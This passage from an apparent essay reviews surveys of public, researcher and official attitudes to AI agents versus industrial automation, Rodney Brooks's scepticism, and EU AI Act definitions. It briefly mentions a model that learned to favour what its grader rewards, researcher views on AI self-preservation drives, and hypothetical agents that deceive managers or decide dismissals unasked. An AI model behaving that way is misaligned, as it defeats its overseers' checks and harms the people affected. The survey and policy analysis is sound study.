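| autonomously takes off, flies and lands airplanes | −13.0 | 37.0 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 4.9 | 20.9 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| determines warfare | 72.0 | 66.4 |

Flying an airplane is demanding, but it is a single task with a well-defined purpose and a long history of automation. "Independent decisions that affect our lives" could cover almost anything. The experts rated the independent decisions 63 points riskier than the airplane, while the public rated them only 16 points riskier. This is some evidence that the public distinguishes less sharply between a machine with a set task and one with a broad remit. Most of the difference arises because the airplane worried the public far more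 than the experts. If people were transferring beliefs between the two kinds of system, they were probably applying their fears about general AI to the narrow machine, rather than the reverse.

The comparison has weaknesses because different people rated the two scenarios, and averages move towards the middle when respondents disagree or answer carelessly. Respondents also had to give five ratings for each of fifteen scenarios, or 75 in total. (Brauner and colleagues left one of the five, risk to society, out of their analysis because it was so close to personal risk.) The median member of the public finished the survey in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating even before counting the other questions, so the results record quick impressions.

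The public did not share the belief that people can always control a machine. Its average rating for the likelihood that humans will no longer be able to control AI was +18.1, compared with −24.2 among experts. The experts may know more about how AI works, but their answers are still forecasts, made in early 2023, before companies had deployed anything like the agents of 2026. The gap between the two averages therefore does not measure the public's error.

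Perceived risk also weighed more heavily in the public's overall judgements than in experts'. When two people saw the same benefit but one saw 10 points more risk, that person's overall rating was typically 3.6 points lower among the public and 2.0 points lower among experts. Misjudging a risk could therefore affect the public's overall view of AI more than experts'.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers grouped scenarios with similar ratings and found two main clusters. In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, Petrova (2026) describes one cluster as supportive systems, such as health monitors and city planning tools, which both experts and the public generally approved of. The other contained autonomous systems that make political decisions or determine warfare, which the public was quicker than experts to see as a severe threat.

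These clusters do not match the distinction between industrial automation and general agents. A program that picks military targets may do only that job, while a supportive assistant may do a great many. The method also grouped scenarios by how people rated them, so it could have put war and political decisions together only because people disliked both. People seem to treat a machine that helps them differently from one that has power over them. That difference matters for risk, but it depends more on the role people give a system than on how general the system is.

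### Does working with robots change people's views?

If people judge AI by their experience of factory machines, people who work with these machines should judge it differently from others. Tuuli Turja and Atte Oksanen analysed Eurobarometer data from 27 EU countries and found that people with experience of robots were more accepting of robots at work. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel used several rounds of the same survey and found that Europeans' attitudes to robots became less favourable between 2012 and 2017.

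Robots were becoming more common in those years, so the idea that more contact with robots improves attitudes cannot alone explain both findings. Both findings could still be true, because only a minority of people work with robots and the rest form their opinions from other sources, such as the news.

People with experience of robots tend to be more accepting of them, but the experience may not be the cause, because workers are not assigned to robots at random. Suppose 40% of workers like machines, and 20% of those workers take jobs with robots, compared with 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 workers, 80 who like machines and 30 others would then work with robots. About 73% of the people working with robots would like machines, compared with 36% of the remaining workers, though no one's opinion had changed. Workers who have had a bad experience may also leave, and employers who install robots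 may differ from others in pay and training.

Statistical adjustment accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. Zhang and Dafoe found that 58% of Americans with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 41% of all respondents. This experience still predicted support after they adjusted for age, gender, education, income and several other characteristics. But they could not rule out that curiosity about technology leads people both to learn programming and to support AI.

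Even if using robots does change people's attitudes, the effect might not extend beyond the kind of robot they have used. A welder who has come to trust the robot in the next cell may still dislike the idea of one in a classroom. *What we feel about robots* (Dario Krpan and Frédéric Basso, LSE, 2024) describes seven studies with 9,274 participants in the UK and US. Krpan and Basso had people list the areas where robots work and sorted these into 28 domains, including industry, education, hospitality and creative work. They then asked what people thought, felt and did in response to robots in each domain, and the answers varied greatly.

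The Eurobarometer studies covered robots, not general agents, so they cannot show whether trust in robots carries over to agents. A better test would follow workers from before their factory installs robots until well afterwards, and compare them with workers at similar factories without robots. Researchers would ask both groups about a robot arm and an AI agent. If the new robots changed opinions of the arm but not of the agent, that would be evidence against trust carrying over.

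### Recent polls on jobs, harm and superintelligence

Americans' general worry about AI rose quickly and then levelled off. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

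The rise came in the months after the release of ChatGPT. Factory robots did not change suddenly then, so people who became more worried were probably reacting to chatbots or to news about them. A public that judged AI only by older machines would not have reacted so fast. But worry then barely changed as AI became much more capable, for instance at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Pew asks only whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, so its surveys could easily miss a change in what people thought AI systems could do.

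In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. The history of automation might shape opinions about jobs more than other opinions about AI, but these answers don't show where people's expectations came from. People who had learned the history of cash machines and bank tellers might be more hopeful, while those who remember robots replacing welders might be less so. Someone who has never thought about either can also expect job losses after watching an AI agent do office work.

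Polls about harm often use wording that fits both industrial automation and general AI agents. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would "have unintended outcomes that are harmful", and 59.4% thought AI would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Harmful unintended outcomes could come from a controller with a loose sensor or from an agent that deceives its manager. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. About 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate it.

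Survey questions about superintelligence come closer to asking about general agents, but their wording matters even more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two thirds of US adults worry that advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The institute, which campaigns for limits on such systems, counted a chance of 61% or more as likely. This result does not measure how controllable people think advanced AI is, because people can agree that AI without proper safeguards is dangerous whether they think good safeguards would work perfectly or not at all.

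News reports can lose such details. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covered a YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults from October 2025. The headline describes people who expect a catastrophe, but the article's opening describes a belief that AI will surpass ordinary people's abilities and "maybe even one day destroy us all", which makes catastrophe only a possibility.

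Open-ended questions avoid suggesting a particular danger to people. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults in March and April 2026. When asked "Broadly speaking, can you say how you feel about artificial intelligence?", the largest share, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were weak regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few people remarked that even AI's builders did not seem to be in control of it. Loss of control may therefore worry many people when a pollster raises it, even if it is not the first danger they think of.

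The same poll had two questions about AI in war. The first opened with a mention of mass surveillance and "fully autonomous weapons", and most of the comments were opposed. The second included a statement that the US military had used AI to process data and identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, and support for this was the most common position. Respondents may have been more comfortable with a tool that had a specific job than with a weapon that acts alone. They may also have approved of the military operation, or disliked the surveillance in the first question. The two questions differ in too many ways to tell why the responses differed.

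## What surveys show about AI researchers and engineers

People who build AI should be better than the public at telling a machine with a set task from a system that chooses its own steps. They nevertheless disagree about which of the two advanced AI will resemble. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them whether future AIs will be mere tools and whether people will always be able to switch them off. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that someone gives to an AI catastrophe.)

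### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% took part. Respondents had to have graduate-level training in machine learning, a year of experience in the field or a published paper. Academics made up 66% of the sample, industry staff 16% and AI safety researchers 9%.

Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and turned the main ones into nine survey statements for people to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the overall share who agreed and each group's average rating for five of the statements.

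| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
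| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Industry staff were the most inclined to see future AIs as tools, but judging by the averages, the survey included only about 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers. If the two groups held the same views, a gap as large as the one between industry's average of 3.50 and safety researchers' 2.57 would still appear by chance roughly 8% of the time. The gap between academics and safety researchers on switching AIs off is much harder to explain by chance.

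Field then correlated the answers to each pair of statements and drew a network linking pairs whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The first three statements in the table formed one cluster, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", and the last two formed the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent". People's views on when to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists fitted the same pattern. Those who wanted it built soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average of 3.4, and those who wanted it never built gave it 1.8.

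Field's conclusion that experts hold two distinct world views is stronger than the method supports, because the method grouped statements, not people. The same correlations would appear if concern varied smoothly from low to high, without any division into camps. A correlation of 0.25 is also modest, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also agreed with statements from both clusters. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think those risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both.

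The survey also doesn't show where the tool view comes from. Field recorded respondents' experience with machine learning but not with factory automation, and none of the nine statements mentions an industrial machine. One respondent argued from language models instead, writing that large language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Over a third of these experts expect future AI to be a tool, as the box-stacking arm is, but they may have reached that view without thinking about industrial machines.

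### Unfamiliar with the arguments, or unconvinced by them

Many respondents did not know the arguments that worry safety researchers. 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or a fair amount, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract loosely describes the 21% as those who had "heard of" it.) People who knew such terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools, compared with 41% of the rest.

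Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. If so, experts who rely on their experience of ordinary software might change their minds after reading the arguments. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried may seek out the arguments and learn the vocabulary as they read.

Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. People probably apply for such a fellowship because they are concerned and then learn the terms there, so their concern probably came before their knowledge of the terms. But even without the safety researchers, respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" were less likely to agree that people can always turn AIs off. About 26 respondents knew the term, and about four of them agreed. None of the seven safety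 researchers can have agreed, because their average of 1.29 is too low. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out gives about four out of 19, or 21%, which is about half the rate among people who did not know it.

Half the sample expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most did not recognise the name of the argument for it. People can evidently reach this conclusion without knowing the term.

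Field also ran a small experiment that could have distinguished between the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, one by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was the comparison because it did not mention extinction or superhuman AI. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

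This result is only slight evidence against the idea that people are unconcerned because they are uninformed. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Spending a few minutes on one excerpt is also a weak test of how knowing the literature thoroughly would affect concern.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in October 2023. Respondents were asked how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 9% among those who had thought a lot about those effects and 5% among those who had thought little about them.

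The same paper contains a far more striking comparison, but the figures behind it are inconsistent. One appendix table shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The next table gives a median of 5% for both groups. A group's median cannot be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%, so either at least one table contains an error or the two tables describe different people. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

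Evidence of such self-selection is clearer outside the profession. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of catastrophe at 50.5% on average before it began. The AI researchers averaged 16.2% on a similar question. The audience answered more than two years later and the wording differed slightly, but these differences alone are unlikely to have tripled the figure. People who seek out the arguments are often worried already, and Field's data do not rule out that the arguments then worry them more.

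### Whether the questions create the concern

Grace and colleagues invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take their survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The survey's definition of the term was stricter than Zhang and Dafoe's and required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Dietterich pointed out that not every researcher takes it for granted that such machines will exist, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

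The assumption that such machines will be built can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone will ever build them, and a 10% chance that they would then lead to an extremely bad outcome. The researcher puts the overall risk at 4%, but the correct answer to the survey question is 10%. A newspaper that reported this answer without the assumption would make the risk look two and a half times as large as the researcher thinks it is.

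In the organisation's *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research organisation AI Impacts, explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median risk of 5% as the whole sample. These are good reasons to think that worried researchers did not dominate the sample, but Dietterich objected mainly to the questions. A better answer to him is that respondents also received one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment that did not ask them to assume high-level machine intelligence, and the medians were still 5% or 10%.

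Those three questions also show how much wording affects experts' answers. The median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, but 10% for the version with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different, randomly chosen people answered the two versions, so the mention of control probably raised the estimates.

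The language of automation had an even larger effect, though on forecasts of progress rather than risk. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), and others when machines would be able to do every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Yet a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job. Experts may find full automation harder to imagine, but the wording was not the only difference between the questions. The occupation group first estimated dates for four specific jobs, including surgeon, and only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

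An open question lets respondents name their own worries without suggesting extinction to them. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey in mid-2024, and analysed responses from 4,260. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" One respondent wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Of 3,718 answers, 11% concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% concerned existential risk, and another 4% alignment and control.

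O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Almost a quarter of the answers were about people using AI badly, which fits a view of AI as a tool. But the question asked only for the greatest worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. The 3% figure is therefore compatible with the median of 5% that Grace and colleagues found.

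How general respondents expect AI to become seems to affect what they worry about most. Half thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who disagreed, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype.

Each of these surveys could have missed researchers with different views. Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their survey, and they analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited. All the answers also predate the agents of 2026. In 2023, respondents saw at least an even chance that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 listed traits by 2043, except the trait "take actions to attain power". Experts who have since watched agents at work might now give higher or lower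 estimates.

### A builder of factory robots

Field, Grace and O'Donovan set out to survey people who work on AI, but none reports separate answers from engineers who design factory control systems. Their surveys therefore cannot show whether experience with industrial automation makes an expert more likely to see AI as a tool. A fair comparison would require asking control engineers, machine safety engineers and machine-learning researchers the same questions about a robot arm and an AI agent.

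Rodney Brooks has worked in AI research since 1976 and also founded Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that one of them, in Oregon, had run for 35,236 hours when it was shut down in late 2025.

Brooks argues that when people see a machine do one impressive thing, they wrongly assume it can do everything else that a person with that skill could do. A person who can somersault can almost certainly walk across a room with a towel on the floor. A humanoid robot that somersaults in a video may have practised that routine for one particular hard floor, and may slip on the towel. It also cannot open an unfamiliar door, which a four-year-old can do. Brooks calls such robot videos "humanoid robot theater".

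Brooks makes a similar point about language models. When he was adapting a program for a new Apple chip, ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions on which library functions to call. The names looked right, but the functions did not exist. Instructions that detailed would have been good evidence of knowledge if they had come from a human programmer.

This mistake is the opposite of the comforting belief that an agent is just another machine. People who make it assume that a narrow machine is as general as a person, so they could fear a dancing robot, or buy one, for abilities it does not have.

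Since January 2018, Brooks has tested his scepticism by publishing dated predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), he declared two of them correct 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no deployed robot would carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He had seen no convincing demonstration of either. He also points out that Waymo's driverless taxis still rely on remote staff for advice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them blocked junctions, apparently while waiting for a person to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

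Brooks grades his own predictions, and most of them are that a technology will arrive "no earlier than" a given date. Such a prediction can fail only if the technology arrives early, so a forecaster who always picks distant dates will look accurate. Some of Brooks's predictions were nevertheless too optimistic. He expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and judged in January 2026 that they were not.

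His argument holds up well for robots, but the results of 2026 have weakened it for software. In January Brooks described the progress of coding assistants as real but confined to a narrow field. By November, scores had also risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which covers many other kinds of work. Success at one task still doesn't reliably predict success at the next, since even the best agent failed more than half the projects. Brooks also predicted that language models would need a lot of support from other systems to be useful, and the second agent that checked drafts in the index's July round is an example.

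In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks argues from past technology that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread, and that technologies take over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these cycles, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every technology in his examples. The examples, such as the Linux operating system and driverless cars, show that a working demonstration is a poor guide to the date of mass adoption, but they provide little evidence about how much harm one agent could do in the first company to install it.

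Brooks has experience with factory robots, but he does not assume that their safety measures work everywhere. He warns that using the usual red button to cut power to a humanoid that has to balance could make it fall on somebody. Even Rethink's robots, which did not walk, needed a circuit that turned their unpowered motors into brakes so that an arm would not drop on a person underneath.

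## What policymakers say and how laws draw the line

Lawmakers have to define a distinction that the public and researchers can leave vague. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) compared the definitions of AI that researchers prefer with those in policy documents. Using a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook, they sorted each definition by whether it describes thinking or behaviour, and whether it compares AI with humans or with an ideal, such as correctly reaching a specified goal.

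Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019. In the first survey, 18 of the 98 participants wrote their own definition of AI, and 72% of these definitions compared AI with an ideal. In the second, 86 researchers saw one example of each type of definition, and 65% preferred one that compared AI with an ideal. The team then examined 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57% of the definitions in the others compared AI with humans. Sorting definitions involves judgement, and the coders initially agreed on only 56% of those the researchers wrote. As a check, the team looked for the word "human", which appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents.

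Krafft and colleagues worry that defining AI by comparison with humans draws regulators' attention to future machines and away from systems already in use. For instance, 80% of the researchers classed automated licence plate readers as AI, but earlier research had found that city employees did not.

The documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, so they are only indirect evidence of what lawmakers think. The distinction between human and ideal definitions also differs from the one between general agents and industrial automation. The paper's example of an ideal definition, from the European Commission, describes systems that analyse their environment and act with "some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. Except for its requirement that the behaviour be intelligent, the definition fits both the mould controller and the office agent.

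Langer and colleagues (2022) observed that one EU ethics document uses "algorithms", "AI systems" and "robots" for the same thing. Their paper, *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether such terms affect people's judgements.

### Surveys of officials

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 the same questions. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the larger increase among Republicans (43% to 68%). The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so officials, like the public, may have been reacting to chatbots rather than to older machines. More than half did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

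Hatz and colleagues describe no survey questions that treat industrial automation and AI agents separately. Their list of possible AI policies includes both a tax on companies' use of robots and safety rules for AI systems. When 76% of officials supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, some may have been thinking of welding robots and others of chatbots. Hatz and colleagues also describe an earlier survey in which Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. Approval varied widely by use, so officials do not judge everything called AI alike.

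State legislators have more power over AI law. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* analyses survey answers from 129 of them in 44 states, but it studies how AI policy becomes partisan, not how legislators tell one kind of machine from another. These surveys therefore can't show whether officials confuse industrial automation with agents.

### Politicians who reason from past automation

US Vice President J. D. Vance has publicly reasoned about AI by comparing it to older machines. In a March 2025 speech reported by The Washington Times (2025), he said there was "too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs" and recalled that people in the 1970s had expected cash machines to replace bank tellers. Two months later, according to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, he used the same comparison in an interview with *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, calling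 it "the example I always give".

Vance reasons that because cash machines made tellers more productive without replacing them, AI will mostly do the same for other workers. That reasoning depends on people keeping the tasks that the machine cannot do. City Journal reported that in the same interview Vance praised autonomous trucking, where the machine takes over the job's main task.

In a post on X, quoted in NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone's Job*, Vance wrote that people had once blamed factory robots for job losses that came mostly from offshoring, outsourcing and migration, and that "the link between automation and job loss was very weak". NTD supports him with an estimate by the economist David Autor that Chinese imports caused up to 40% of the fall in US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. By that estimate, at least 60% of the fall had other causes,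 which could include automation.

This is the kind of evidence needed to support the first part of the confusion claim, because Vance applies a belief about older machines to AI and gives his reasons. But he was talking about jobs, and Douthat had set existential risk aside when he asked the question, so the answer does not show that Vance thinks an AI agent is as easy to control as a cash machine. Politicians may also choose an example because it persuades voters, even if something else first convinced them.

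Senator Bernie Sanders also grouped the technologies together when he announced a bill to pause the construction of data centres in March 2026. He said that "artificial intelligence and robotics" would affect the economy, privacy and "even our very survival", according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. A welding robot can threaten a welder's job, but it is hardly a threat to human survival. Sanders didn't specify in that sentence which technology he thought would cause which harm, so the quote is weak evidence that he confuses them.

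### What counts as an AI system in the EU

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. It covers some factory machines as well as AI agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate with varying levels of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. A program has enough autonomy if a person types something in and the program produces an output that nobody specified exactly. It can also meet the definition without learning after deployment.

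The Act's definition of an AI system excludes most ordinary software because it requires inference. It does not cover systems that carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons". The mould controller is therefore excluded, because an engineer chose its formula, and so is the box-stacking arm, which follows a programmed pattern. But the Commission's examples of AI systems include a robot arm that learns by trial and error to grasp objects. If a programmed arm and an arm that had learned its movements stacked identical boxes, only the second would be an AI system. The office agent would also meet the definition.

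The definition separates systems by how people built them, not by how many kinds of task they can do. This makes some sense, because learned behaviour is harder to predict than a hand-written rule. But the definition puts an arm that can only stack boxes in the same legal category as an agent that can write to suppliers and change code.

The Commission excludes several kinds of software from the definition, even though some of them can infer in a narrow sense. They include linear regression, database searches, forecasts that repeat a past average, and a chess program that looks ahead using hand-written scoring rules. The Commission treats many years of established use as one sign that a method is simple enough to exclude. Samuel's checkers program is close to the line, since it would resemble the excluded chess program if its weights were fixed but would probably be an AI system if it learned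 them from past games.

Lawyers and campaigners found the distinction hard to follow. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says the draft's examples had no obvious logic, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes a similar complaint. The final version still counts "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques while excluding the chess program, which uses search. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

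The AI Act's definition suits agents better in one respect than the OECD definition that Krafft and colleagues recommended in 2019. The OECD definition described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", while the Act refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The Commission explains that implicit objectives can arise from training data and that people may have to deduce them from a system's behaviour. The Act's wording can therefore cover a model like the late version of o3, which had learned to favour whatever it predicted its grader would reward.

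### General-purpose models and the agents built on them

The Act does use generality as a criterion, but for models rather than complete systems. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, a general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its developer must document it and give information to companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models as well. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

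The AI Act has no separate category for agents built on general-purpose models. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are together enough to cover agents. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

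Deciding whether an agent is an AI system may be easier than deciding which duties apply to it. The heaviest duties for complete systems apply only to "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because a regulated product, such as a machine, depends on it for safety, or because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses that includes employment, education and border management. Classification depends largely on the "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends for the system. That is easy to establish for a welding robot. It is harder for the office agent, because the provider may have intended only general office work, while the manager decides what the agent does each day.

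Suppose the manager tells the agent to choose which night-shift workers to dismiss. This is a high-risk use, and by changing the agent's purpose the factory may take on the legal duties of its provider. Under rules that the EU revised in 2026, the original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Without that help, the factory could still be responsible for proving the safety of an agent it did not build. If the agent instead chooses dismissals without being told to, as the cheapest way to cut costs, the intended purpose is even harder to identify.

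### Machinery after the 2026 amendments

Factory machines already had their own safety law, and under the original AI Act, a machine with high-risk AI would have had to meet both that law and the Act. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and they came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that the overlap with industrial safety laws was a main subject of the final overnight negotiations in May. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the machinery change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

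The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028, a year later than the original date for AI in regulated products.

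The amendments also narrow the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a machine's AI is high-risk. An AI system that only improves performance, automates a task or checks quality does not count, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger people. Applied to the factory, the rules give roughly this result:

| System | AI system under the Act? | Main EU safety rules |
|---|---|---|
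| Mould controller with a hand-written formula | No | Machinery rules |
| Robot arm that learned to grasp boxes | Yes | Machinery rules, with added AI requirements by August 2028 if its AI is high-risk |
| Office agent | Yes | AI Act, with the heaviest duties only for high-risk uses |
| Language model inside the agent | No, but a general-purpose model | AI Act's separate rules for such models |

Industry groups thought the old overlap between the two sets of rules made manufacturers of factory machines pay to comply with rules meant for other systems. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that removing the overlap would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year, though DIGITALEUROPE represents the companies that would save the money. Medical devices did not get the same treatment, so a surgical robot with high-risk AI may still be subject to both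 sets of rules even though a welding robot with similar software is not.

The duplication arose because lawmakers wrote one AI law for every sector and placed it on top of existing product laws. It does not show that they mistook welding robots for general agents. Some of the AI law's requirements also made sense for machines. The amending law gives bias and unpredictable behaviour as examples of AI-specific risks. Bias is a minor concern with an arm that stacks boxes, but unpredictable movement is a serious one if the arm has learned its movements and people work beside it. The 2026 change keeps requirements for such risks and removes the double procedure.

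### Agents as products that a maker tests once

The other possible error is to regulate an agent as if it were a finished product. Product safety law usually requires a manufacturer to assess one type of machine and then lets it sell identical copies. The amended Act applies this logic to high-risk AI systems already on the market when the new duties begin. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before then, it can generally go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

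This works for a palletising arm, because the thousandth arm has the same motors and program as the first. Two copies of an agent may have the same design but very different powers, as when one can read invoices and the other can also pay them and write to every supplier. A manager can give an agent another password without changing its design. For fixed machines, product law seldom had to answer questions such as whether a new permission amounts to a "significant change" in design.

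Still, the Act uses more than one test. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, and older systems lose their exemption if their design changes significantly. The developer of a model with systemic risk has continuing duties whatever people use the model for. The 2026 amendments also put the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems provided by the underlying model's developer or another company in the same group. One authority can therefore examine both a model and the agent its developer builds on it, but national authorities still oversee agents from unrelated companies.

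A harder case is an agent that does harm without breaking down, such as one that puts off cleaning a sensor to meet an output target. If the agent came with the palletising line, the line's maker could argue that it only optimises performance. The exception for dangerous failures should cover the agent if "failure" includes a bad decision, but a lawyer could reply that it met its target, so it neither failed nor malfunctioned. Engineers of older machines rarely faced this argument, because a machine that injured someone while following its program was usually in a situation its designers had not planned for.

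The amendments mention agents in a new annex, which lists the kinds of technology that outside assessors can apply to inspect. Its last entry covers emerging technologies that fit no other code, "including Agentic AI". EU lawmakers therefore recognise that assessing an agent may take different expertise from assessing other AI, but they have not written separate duties for agents.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

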